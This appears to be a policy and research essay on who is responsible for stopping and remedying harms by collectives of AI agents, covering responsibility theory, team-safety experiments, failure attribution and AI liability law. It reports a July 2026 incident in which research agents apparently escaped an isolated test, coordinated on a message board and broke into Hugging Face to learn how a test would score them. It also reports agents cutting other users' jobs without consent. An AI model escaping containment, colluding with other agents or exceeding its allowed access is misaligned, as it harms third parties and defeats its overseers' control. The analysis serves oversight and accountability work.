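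More than one coalition can have a duty to stop the agents. Without any alerts, if the lab, the host, and the target and issuer together all act whenever they notice, the expected cost is 11.3. This is lower than with the lab alone, despite the duplicated work. It falls to 8.9 if the host acts only when the lab has not, and the target and issuer act only when neither the lab nor the host has. Re-forming raises that to only 10.4, because the host seldom has to act.

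This supports an order of default duty-holders, starting with whoever runs the agents. But each party must be able to find out whether the one before it has acted, which requires a duty to share information. The benefit also depends on the parties detecting incidents independently, because the later ones would add almost nothing if everyone relied on the same monitoring product and missed the same incidents.

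### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* is an impossibility theorem that might seem to threaten all such assignments. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, consider collectives of humans and AI agents and ask when anyone can divide responsibility for an outcome among the individuals. They require four things of a division:

- Attributability: only those whose own actions affected the outcome have a share.
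- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to one.

The theorem has three background assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and acting independently on private information. A party can foresee an outcome if and only if it can affect that outcome. The feedback in every loop of influence settles into a single stable result.

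Two further conditions must hold. At least one loop must contain both a human and an AI agent, as when a doctor corrects a diagnostic system that then adapts to the doctor, and the AI agents in such loops must be highly autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and one for how much of its beliefs the supervisor cannot know. The lowest product among these agents must exceed 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest mixed loop. If all the conditions hold, no division of responsibility meets the four requirements.

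Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so under attributability nobody else can have a share. If the lowest product is L, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − L, so no share can be larger than that. The n shares then add up to at most n(1 − L), which is less than one when L is above the threshold. In a trading system with a loop of three and L = 0.7, each share is at most 0.3, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The hospital example, with L = 0.175, is well below its threshold of 0.667.

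The theorem limits how accountability can be divided after the event, but it doesn't limit forward-looking duties. Tibebu and Shemtaga define an accountability framework as the shares of responsibility plus a "remedy function" that assigns remedies to parties, and all four requirements constrain only the shares. Duties also don't have to add up to one, so the lab and the host can each have a full duty to stop the same agents. A duty to halt the agents when an alarm is raised doesn't require anyone to foresee which harm would follow.

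Even as a result about blame, the theorem is less secure than it looks. The foreseeability requirement caps a share of responsibility at a probability, which is a different kind of quantity. If someone drops a brick from a bridge with a one in ten chance of hitting a car, and it hits one, they can have at most a tenth of the responsibility, and there is nobody else to take the rest. Completeness therefore fails even without an AI agent or a loop. This also undermines the claim that a satisfactory division always exists below the threshold, since the proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least one.

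The step that limits foresight is also doubtful, because it infers how improbable an outcome must seem from how little one party knows about another's private beliefs. If agents nearly always take more of a shared resource, anyone can predict its depletion without knowing their reasoning. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated collectives, which, as they acknowledge, checks its internal consistency but not its fit to real systems.

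They also conclude that transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. But on their definition, an agent becomes less autonomous when its supervisor learns more about its beliefs, so monitoring can bring a system below the horizon. The theorem doesn't cover loops without humans, and the message board of July 2026 was mostly a loop among AI agents.

Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning accountability to coalitions instead of individuals. They add that the impossibility disappears if accountability requires only that the collective as a whole caused the outcome, although under their own assumptions they would also have to drop the limit on individual foresight.

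### Where the calculation breaks down

The phrase "whatever the others do" covers only the actions included in the model. A model of OpenAI's July test would probably have had no action by which one agent could leave a message for another. It would therefore have shown that the test's designers had ruled out a collective, when one formed within hours. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani) gives a systematic way to build a strategic model from a causal one. This reduces the work, but any action missing from the causal model will also be missing from the strategic model.

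Harms raise the same difficulty because someone must describe the bad states in advance. Hardly anyone would have listed "agents break into Hugging Face to learn how a test will score them". A broader description, such as "an agent reaches the internet from an isolated test", would have covered the attack even if no one had foreseen it. But the broader the description, the more often harmless events will trigger a disruptive response.

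Yazdanpanah and colleagues also assume a judge who knows every state the system was in and how it moved between them. For judges who know less, they distinguish two attitudes. A cautious judge holds a group responsible only if it is responsible in every history that fits the evidence, and a credulous one if it is responsible in at least one. They suggest that caution suits the search for a killer, while a physician looking for the virus behind a death may prefer to be credulous. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to be cautious about blame and more credulous about duties to check or pause, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken accusation.

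Finally, there may be too many coalitions to check. Forty companies can form more than a trillion. Unless P equals NP, an open question in computer science, no efficient general method exists for checking even one coalition under imperfect information. Jiang and Naumov show that the same holds for checking whether a fixed order of decisions is free of responsibility gaps or free of diffusion.

The calculation is still manageable in small cases, and one can start with single parties and pairs that have access to the agents. Symmetry also helps. The database case has 847,660,528 minimal coalitions of ten companies, but they are all alike, so the calculation easily shows that ten companies must withdraw, though it doesn't favor any particular ten. If the companies run equal numbers of agents, each could instead withdraw a quarter of its agents. That would be fairer, but it would require all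 forty companies to take part.

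## Naming a responsible agent inside an AI team

Whoever has a duty to stop a group of AI agents must first notice that something is wrong. An operator with thousands of agents cannot read everything they write, so it may give one agent the job of watching the others, testing what they produce and reporting problems. People would naturally call this agent "responsible" for safety, which makes it sound as if the operator has also decided the agent can be blamed.

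Assigning an AI agent a task is separate from blaming it for failing. A smoke alarm has the task of detecting smoke and sounding a warning. If it stays silent during a fire, nobody blames the alarm, but somebody will ask who last checked the battery. An AI agent's task leaves much more to its judgment. Even so, an operator only needs evidence that the agent will do the task well enough before assigning it. To blame the agent, the operator would need evidence that it grasps moral reasons and meets List's other conditions, which experiments on teamwork do not test.

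### What a role contains

Software designers gave responsibilities to programs long before today's AI agents existed. In the Gaia method for designing multi-agent systems, a role's responsibilities determine how the agent in that role should behave. According to the reference page *Concept*, these responsibilities include bringing about certain states and preserving others. Designers can use the method without deciding whether the program is a moral agent.

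*Prospective Responsibility for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), a paper from Manchester, develops a similar idea from the philosophical literature. It treats prospective, or forward-looking, responsibility as something that changes an agent's goals, priorities and actions as circumstances change. A responsibility can include tasks to complete, properties to maintain and further responsibilities to fulfil.

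Suppose one agent is the safety lead of a team writing a program for a hospital. The lead is responsible for a task, running the finished program on real records, and for a property, keeping the share of missed cases below 5%. Because of the second responsibility, it must test again whenever a colleague changes the program. The lead may also have a sub-responsibility for the quality of the data. If it asks another agent to look for missing entries, it must check whether that agent did so. A designer can use this description to write the lead's instructions, but experiments are needed to show whether the lead will follow them.

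### Why teams missed what single agents caught

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 tasks, teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but were less aligned with the standards their developers had trained into them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

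In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of them sepsis cases. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated only 27 of the sepsis patients, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between cost and safety, which was scored as the percentage of sepsis cases caught.

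A single agent did the whole job, while in the team a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with the two weaker models. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

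Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, by which they mean that agents who would prevent a harm if alone fail to do so in a team. Jiang and Naumov use the phrase in a different, formal sense. Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the records of each run and mark whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to correct it. Averaged over the models, agents saw the harm in only about 27% of the ordinary team's runs. In most runs, therefore, the agents could not have ignored the problem, because none of them had looked.

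Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points, so diffusion of responsibility would account for 84% of the gap. On the news task it accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The 84% is less certain than the gap because the researchers assigned agents to teams at random but only observed whether they ran tests, and some other feature of a run might have affected both the testing and the score.

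The coders had some reason to act as they did. Developers train agents to follow their instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work whenever it sees fit would be dangerous in other ways. But if each of eight coders stays within its own part, none of them has the job of making the whole program safe.

### What a named lead changed

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team worked. The table shows the estimated gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across the five models.

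| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. They seem to work differently. The lead made it more likely that somebody would test and correct the program, while the document hardly affected testing and probably made each coder more cautious.

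The group chat helped Mythos Preview a good deal on the sepsis task but did nothing for Opus 4.6. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably close the gap either, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the program's safety was also not enough, which bears out Miller's worry about duties that belong to everybody. Telling coders to refer concerns to the manager was not enough either, probably because coders who never ran the program had few concerns to refer.

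All eight coders could already read and edit the shared files. Unlike the rest, the lead also had a mandate to examine the work as a whole and the authority to act on what it found. An operator can supply both in a few sentences of instructions, and can measure their effect without knowing whether the lead has any sense of duty.

A high safety score does not by itself mean that the team chose well, since a program that treated every patient would score perfectly but cost $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their standard because it reflects how a fully informed and aligned decision-maker would handle the trade-off, but the single agent may itself have been too cautious or not cautious enough.

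### When each agent has a different user

In these experiments the whole team worked for one client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each act for a different person in four simulated settings:

- Computing budget: the agents of 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Software release: four developers' agents each try to get a correction into a shared program before a deadline.
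- Clinic: patients' agents look for urgent appointments in a calendar that is already full.
- Group order: personal assistants fill a shared food order or travel booking, and one user has made a special request.

Paliskara and colleagues compared the group in each setting with one coordinator that served every user, and the groups generally did worse. In the computing budget setting, groups running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Agents in larger groups were also less likely to act. Among agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, 66% took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen.

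Adding a lead that directed the others and had no jobs of its own improved the Claude groups' results with the computing budget at every group size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody in the leaderless groups took responsibility for setting priorities.

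A lead was less useful in the other settings. In the software release, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a lead. In the clinic, telling every agent to book urgent patients that day, act on what it heard and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% with a coordinator.

In the group order, the agent that placed the order had often not yet received the message containing the special request. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases and found that letting only a lead place the order met the request 47% of the time, about the same as the 46% for an unchanged rerun. Having the software block the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. Naming a lead can help when nobody is making a decision, but not when the lead hasn't read the message it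 needs. In that case, whoever runs the ordering system is responsible for the remedy.

A lead also needs more justification when its team serves many people. To rank jobs by value, it must put somebody's job last, and that person may never have agreed to let it decide. In the computing experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs, without being asked or getting consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, but the affected users would have had good reason to complain. A lead could make the same cuts legitimately if its authority came from someone all the users already accept, such as the laboratory that owns the budget or the clinic that keeps the calendar.

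### Finding the agent at fault afterwards

One could wait until a team fails and then work out which agent caused the failure, instead of naming an agent in advance. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Who&When of failures from 127 teams of AI agents. For each failure, they looked for the decisive error, the earliest action that would have turned failure into success if the agent had got it right. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling 184 failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

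Language models did much worse than the experts. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Methods have improved since. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reorganises the record of a run around the points where agents hand work to one another. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps by how likely each is to be decisive. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

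| Source | Failures | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When | 69.6 | 46.2 |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, with 156 steps on average | 52.3 | 23.6 |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, with planted errors | 85.1 | 88.5 |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, with natural errors | – | 27.1 |

Results also differ between the two parts of Who&When. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 71.2% for the agent and 55.2% for the step on the shorter runs, which come from teams assembled by an algorithm. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, achieved 74.1% and 32.8% on the longer runs, which come from a team designed by hand. Neither method had access to the correct answers to the teams'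 tasks. Luo and colleagues' method did have them on Who&When, an advantage that investigators of a real accident often lack.

The high scores on Who&When Pro call for some caution. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers took successful runs, planted an error in each, and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the cause certain, but the same attribution method found the right step in only 27% of the natural failures in TraceElephant. When Duan and colleagues tested it on kinds of team it had not been trained on, it was right about 49% of the time, no better than always choosing the last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that such scores can largely reflect where the labelled error tends to occur in a run.

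Sometimes there may be no single right answer about which agent caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts label failures from several perspectives because they can reasonably disagree about the cause. In the sepsis teams, each coder may have written its part as asked, and the program failed patients because none of them tested the whole program. One could name the manager, which never assigned the test, or any of the eight coders that could have run it. The definition of a decisive error also assumes that only one agent acts at a time, which was not true of the hundreds of agents on the July message board.

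If an operator names a lead beforehand, it can start after a failure by checking whether the lead did its job, which is easier than finding the decisive error. It can search the records for a test of the finished program and a report of the result. If there are none, the lead did not do its job. Developers still need to trace errors to correct them.

### When a named agent is not enough

Naming a responsible agent does not always help. On the news task, teams of Opus 4.1 agents with a safety lead scored about 6 points lower than teams without one. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so a lead probably shared many of its colleagues' blind spots. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only cooperative teams, in which the lead never had to oppose colleagues who were determined to break a rule. In the July attack, one agent paused over its lack of authority but carried on after another posted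 GO, which suggests that such opposition might be hard.

One precaution is to keep the lead outside the team's chain of command. Srinivasan and colleagues tried this with teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as evading sanctions. An ethics lead with explicit authority over the team, but outside its usual lines of delegation, raised the ethical scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent. An operator could also run the lead on a different model or hide the team's attempts at persuasion from it, though hiding them would leave the lead knowing less about what the team was doing.

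A lead agent that can change any file can do more damage than the other agents if its judgment is bad, so an operator might let it only watch, report and perhaps pause the work. Results from the advisory leads in the computing experiment suggest that this can be enough to improve priorities. But the sepsis leads could also correct the program themselves, and it isn't clear how much of their success depended on that.

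Someone also has to name the lead. Paliskara and colleagues point out that one cannot assume a lead exists in systems that arise on their own. Even planned teams often combine agents from different companies, as Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes in a blog post on liability, and it may be unclear whose instructions should give a lead its authority. For unplanned groups, each developer could tell all its agents to alert a person whenever they are working with agents they were not meant to contact. One report would be enough, but copies of one model with similar instructions do not act independently and can all stay silent for the same reason. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting, the chance of no reports would be less than one in 100,000. Yet in July none of them checked in with a human, according to an interview that Fowler (2026) quotes in *Fragments*.

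A person or organisation must therefore answer for the role. Someone must decide what the lead has to report and to whom, and someone must have a duty to act on the report. Otherwise, it may achieve as little as OpenAI's alert of 27 June did. In the Manchester model's terms, the lead's role would be a sub-responsibility within the operator's responsibility, and the operator would still be responsible for maintaining a property whether or not the lead does its part.

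The operator can also test the lead before relying on it. Who&When Pro planted errors in successful runs, and the operator could do the same in a trial run and count how many the lead reports. If the lead misses too many, the operator should retrain or replace it, and in the meantime have people monitor the agents or run fewer of them.

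## Legal duties to monitor, report and correct

Some laws now require operators to monitor their agents. Legal duties to repair damage regardless of fault are much older than AI agents. British law on contaminated land is a good example because it sets out who has the duty by default, and in what order.

Under *Part IIA Contaminated Land* of the Environmental Protection Act 1990, the authority first looks for anyone who "caused or knowingly permitted" the polluting substances to be in the ground. If a reasonable inquiry finds nobody, responsibility passes to the current owner or occupier of the land. If the authority cannot find an owner or occupier either, or the Act exempts them, the Scottish Government's guide for authorities, *Environmental Protection Act 1990* (2006), calls the case an "orphan linkage". In the simplest of these cases, the authority should bear the cost of any clean-up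 itself. Someone who learns of the pollution and lets it stay has "knowingly permitted" it, and so belongs to the same group as the polluter. An operator whose staff see agents misbehaving and let them run would be in much the same position.

Two further rules deal with problems that also arise in AI collectives. Anyone who puts a substance in the ground is also responsible for what it turns into through a chemical reaction or biological process. By analogy, a company that releases agents that are harmless on their own would have to deal with what they do once they start working with others. The authority can hold polluters responsible even when no single polluter left enough of a substance to require a clean-up. Under a similar rule, the authority could divide the cost of restoring Lawford-Smith's lake among the hundred people who littered it.

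The order works less well when companies change hands. Estates Gazette describes a case about 11 homes in Doncaster, built in the 1960s on a former gasworks. The Environment Agency removed the coal tar beneath them and tried to recover the cost from a company that had inherited the business of the old gas industry. New Law Journal reports that the House of Lords ruled against the agency in June 2007 because "caused or knowingly permitted" does not cover everyone who inherits a polluter's liabilities. The householders were next in the statutory order, although the Act requires an authority to consider hardship before it recovers its costs. AI companies also merge and sell off products, so a law on AI agents would have to state whether the buyer takes on the duties. Unlike contaminated land, agents can move from one host to another within an hour, so a rule that made the current host responsible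 could encourage hosts to pass the agents on to someone else.

Economists have a different reason for making someone other than the wrongdoer pay. In *The Costs of Accidents*, Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider, which the Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* explains as the party that can prevent or remedy the situation most cheaply. This test is close to asking who is best placed to act, but it concentrates on cost. It also has a weakness for AI collectives, because Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that when the parties cannot tell which of them has the lowest costs, they all take too little care. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, adds that the person who seems to be the cheapest avoider, such as a doctor using a diagnostic system, often has no control over the risks built into it. Segal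 would place liability on whoever can best observe and govern those risks at scale, judged by control over such things as training data and monitoring. An article in Lawfare similarly treats the developer as the least-cost avoider. This is plausible when one company runs all the agents, but if they belong to forty companies, the provider of the service they all use may be able to observe more of their activity than any developer can.

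### The duties now in force or on their way

The European Union's AI Act assigns most of its duties to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them. Four of these duties resemble remedial responsibility. They apply to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure:

- Corrective action (Article 20): a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
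- Monitoring by deployers (Article 26): a deployer must watch how the system operates. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.
- Post-market monitoring (Article 72): a provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.
- Incident reporting (Article 73): a provider must report serious incidents to the national authority and investigate them.

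The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed some of the dates. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text, the first three sections of Chapter III, including Articles 20 and 26, apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

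Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026 because they are outside Chapter III. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the deferral covers only that chapter. But Chapter III also contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is unclear which systems a provider would have to report on before December 2027. Until then, the duty to report seems to be in force but to cover almost no systems.

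Under *Article 73 reporting of serious incidents*, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives shorter limits of 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report and add to it later. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has informed the authority. An operator that deletes its agents' messages while shutting them down could easily break this rule.

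Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) repeat the Act's definition of a serious incident, which depends on effects, such as serious harm to property or the environment. The definition therefore applies whether a single program, a group agent or a borderline collective produced the harm. A "widespread infringement", by contrast, is an act or omission contrary to EU law that harms people in several member states. An AI collective is not itself subject to EU law, so a person or company would have to commit the infringement.

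Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay and to keep their models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Omnibus also reworded Article 25, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws. If somebody turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access, unless the original provider had ruled out such a use. This kind of undemanding duty to share information made the host's easy remedy usable in the invented example of the laboratory and the host.

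US states have legislated before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act gives large developers 72 hours to report and provides for fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting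 in 2028.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit in advance what agents can do and access, make named people accountable for them, and monitor them after launch. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

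| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | What they must do | By when | Does it depend on group agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Reason to think the system breaks the rules | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Immediately, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| EU Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Use of the system; signs of risk | Monitor, suspend use, inform others | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
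| EU Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Putting the system on the market | Collect and analyse performance data | Throughout its lifetime; applies since August 2026 | No |
| EU Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident probably linked to the system | Report and investigate | 15, 10 or 2 days; applies since August 2026 | No, but someone must link a system to the harm |
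| EU Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Report to the AI Office | Without undue delay; applies since August 2025 | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Report to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Report to the state | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |
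| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Each year | Undergo an independent audit | From 2028 | No |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations using agents | Planning and running agents | Limit, supervise and monitor them | No deadline; voluntary | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Their own commitment | Form safety teams, hire auditors | 31 December 2026; voluntary | No |

### What these duties miss

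The most obvious gap is for models that a company uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that drove the July attack. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before release. Some of the agents ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI may have had to report on that model, but apparently not on the research model, which carried out most of the attack.

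OpenAI stated in its August report that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. If so, this gap leaves the legal duties lightest where the model is most dangerous. SB 53 goes somewhat further by requiring the largest developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks and regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state.

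SB 53 would still not have covered much of what happened in July. It defines most critical safety incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July agents met these conditions. The signals that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would have been even harder to fit into the law's categories, though a report at that stage would have been the most useful.

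Thresholds for single models or companies are another difficulty. A thousand agents running on small models could do serious damage together without any of the models coming near 10^26 operations. The agents could also belong to forty companies that each fall below New York's revenue threshold of $500 million. Applying the law does not require deciding whether such a collective is an agent, but it does require identifying the model, system or company involved. Supervision may also be divided, because under the Omnibus the AI Office has sole competence over most systems built on a general-purpose model by that model's own provider, while national authorities supervise many others. A collective that includes both kinds of system could have several supervisors, each seeing only part of it.

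Reporting deadlines are also long compared with how fast agents act. The Next Web reports that the July agents did much of their damage inside 13 hours, so a report three days later can warn other companies but cannot stop the attack. Kolt (2026) doubts more generally that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible. An alarm that triggers an automatic pause would be an example of such infrastructure.

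Finally, none of the duties in the table requires a company to respond to an outsider. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but thousands of unwanted edits to a wiki would hardly qualify, so the moderators of the German wiki would be little better off today.

### How neglecting a duty becomes a fault

These duties are forward-looking, but a company that neglects one can be at fault afterwards. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, use Goodin's account of seeing to it that something happens. On this account, one must make sure that a process is under way that will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it doesn't. Post-market monitoring and corrective action in the AI Act correspond closely to the second and third steps.

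Someone can fulfil such a responsibility without guaranteeing the result. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of the director of a public transport company, who must see to it that the drivers are qualified and the vehicles well maintained. If a storm or a terrorist attack injures passengers, she may still have done everything her responsibility required. By the same reasoning, she can neglect her responsibility even if no accidents happen.

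Neglect can make someone accountable for a harm in two ways. If the duty was to do something specific, such as filing a report within 15 days, an accuser has to show that the failure to do it caused the harm. If the duty was to ensure that a certain kind of harm did not occur, and the duty-holder did not supervise properly, the harm itself is reason enough to demand an explanation, and the accuser doesn't have to prove that better supervision would have prevented it. In either case, a duty-holder with an excuse, such as reasonable ignorance, deserves no blame. Regulators can often fine a company for failing to report even if no harm occurred.

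OpenAI has a weak excuse of ignorance because some of its staff had seen the agents' message boards in May and June. It also could not easily compare the agents to the director's storm, since it had trained and run them itself. Any blame on these grounds would be for the company's own neglect, whether or not the Board was an agent. A responsibility gap can still remain, because a fairly small lapse in supervision can allow a very large harm, and it would be unjust to blame the person who lapsed as if they had planned the whole attack.

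Van de Poel and Sand also discuss people who take responsibility for something they do not yet control. They compare this to making a promise, which creates new obligations, including in this case an obligation to gain the necessary control. The companies in the White House accord have done something similar. Nobody could have blamed them in August for lacking an outside auditor, but if they still lack one in January, people can blame them for breaking a commitment.

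### Liability after the July attack

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is a hard test for this approach because it depends on intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) explain in *AI Gone Rogue* that one offence covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They think a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with safeguards disabled and a route to the internet. Victims can also sue under the Act, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers.

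This offence covers reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional. OpenAI intended its agents to hack, but only inside the test. The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't resolve this, because in both a person intended the access but not the damage. Robert Morris released a self-replicating program that he meant to enter other people's computers, and it spread further than he expected. Porsche deliberately sent its customers' cars a software update that allegedly damaged them. Accusing OpenAI would require showing that somebody at the company intended the access, or attributing the agents' intentions to the company. American courts attribute employees' intentions to their employers, but as of August 2026 no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion. If a court did attribute the agents' intentions to OpenAI, it might have to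 consider what the agents, or the group, intended, so the question of agency could matter here.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Recklessness usually has a less strict meaning, which is knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Under that meaning, the alert of 27 June would be important evidence, but prosecutors would still have to prove intentional access.

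A civil claim for negligence fits the facts better, since it requires only that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable harm. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Calo expects courts to require proof of negligence rather than impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. He notes that negligence is harder for victims to prove while there are few settled norms of reasonable AI safety. The duties in the table could help supply those norms, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. Calo also thinks proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", and this applies to every laboratory that has read OpenAI's account.

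Victims may not need to work out which agent did what. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the software. A court might similarly infer fault when hundreds of one company's agents leave a test that was supposed to contain them. If the agents belonged to forty companies, the inference against any one of them would be much weaker.

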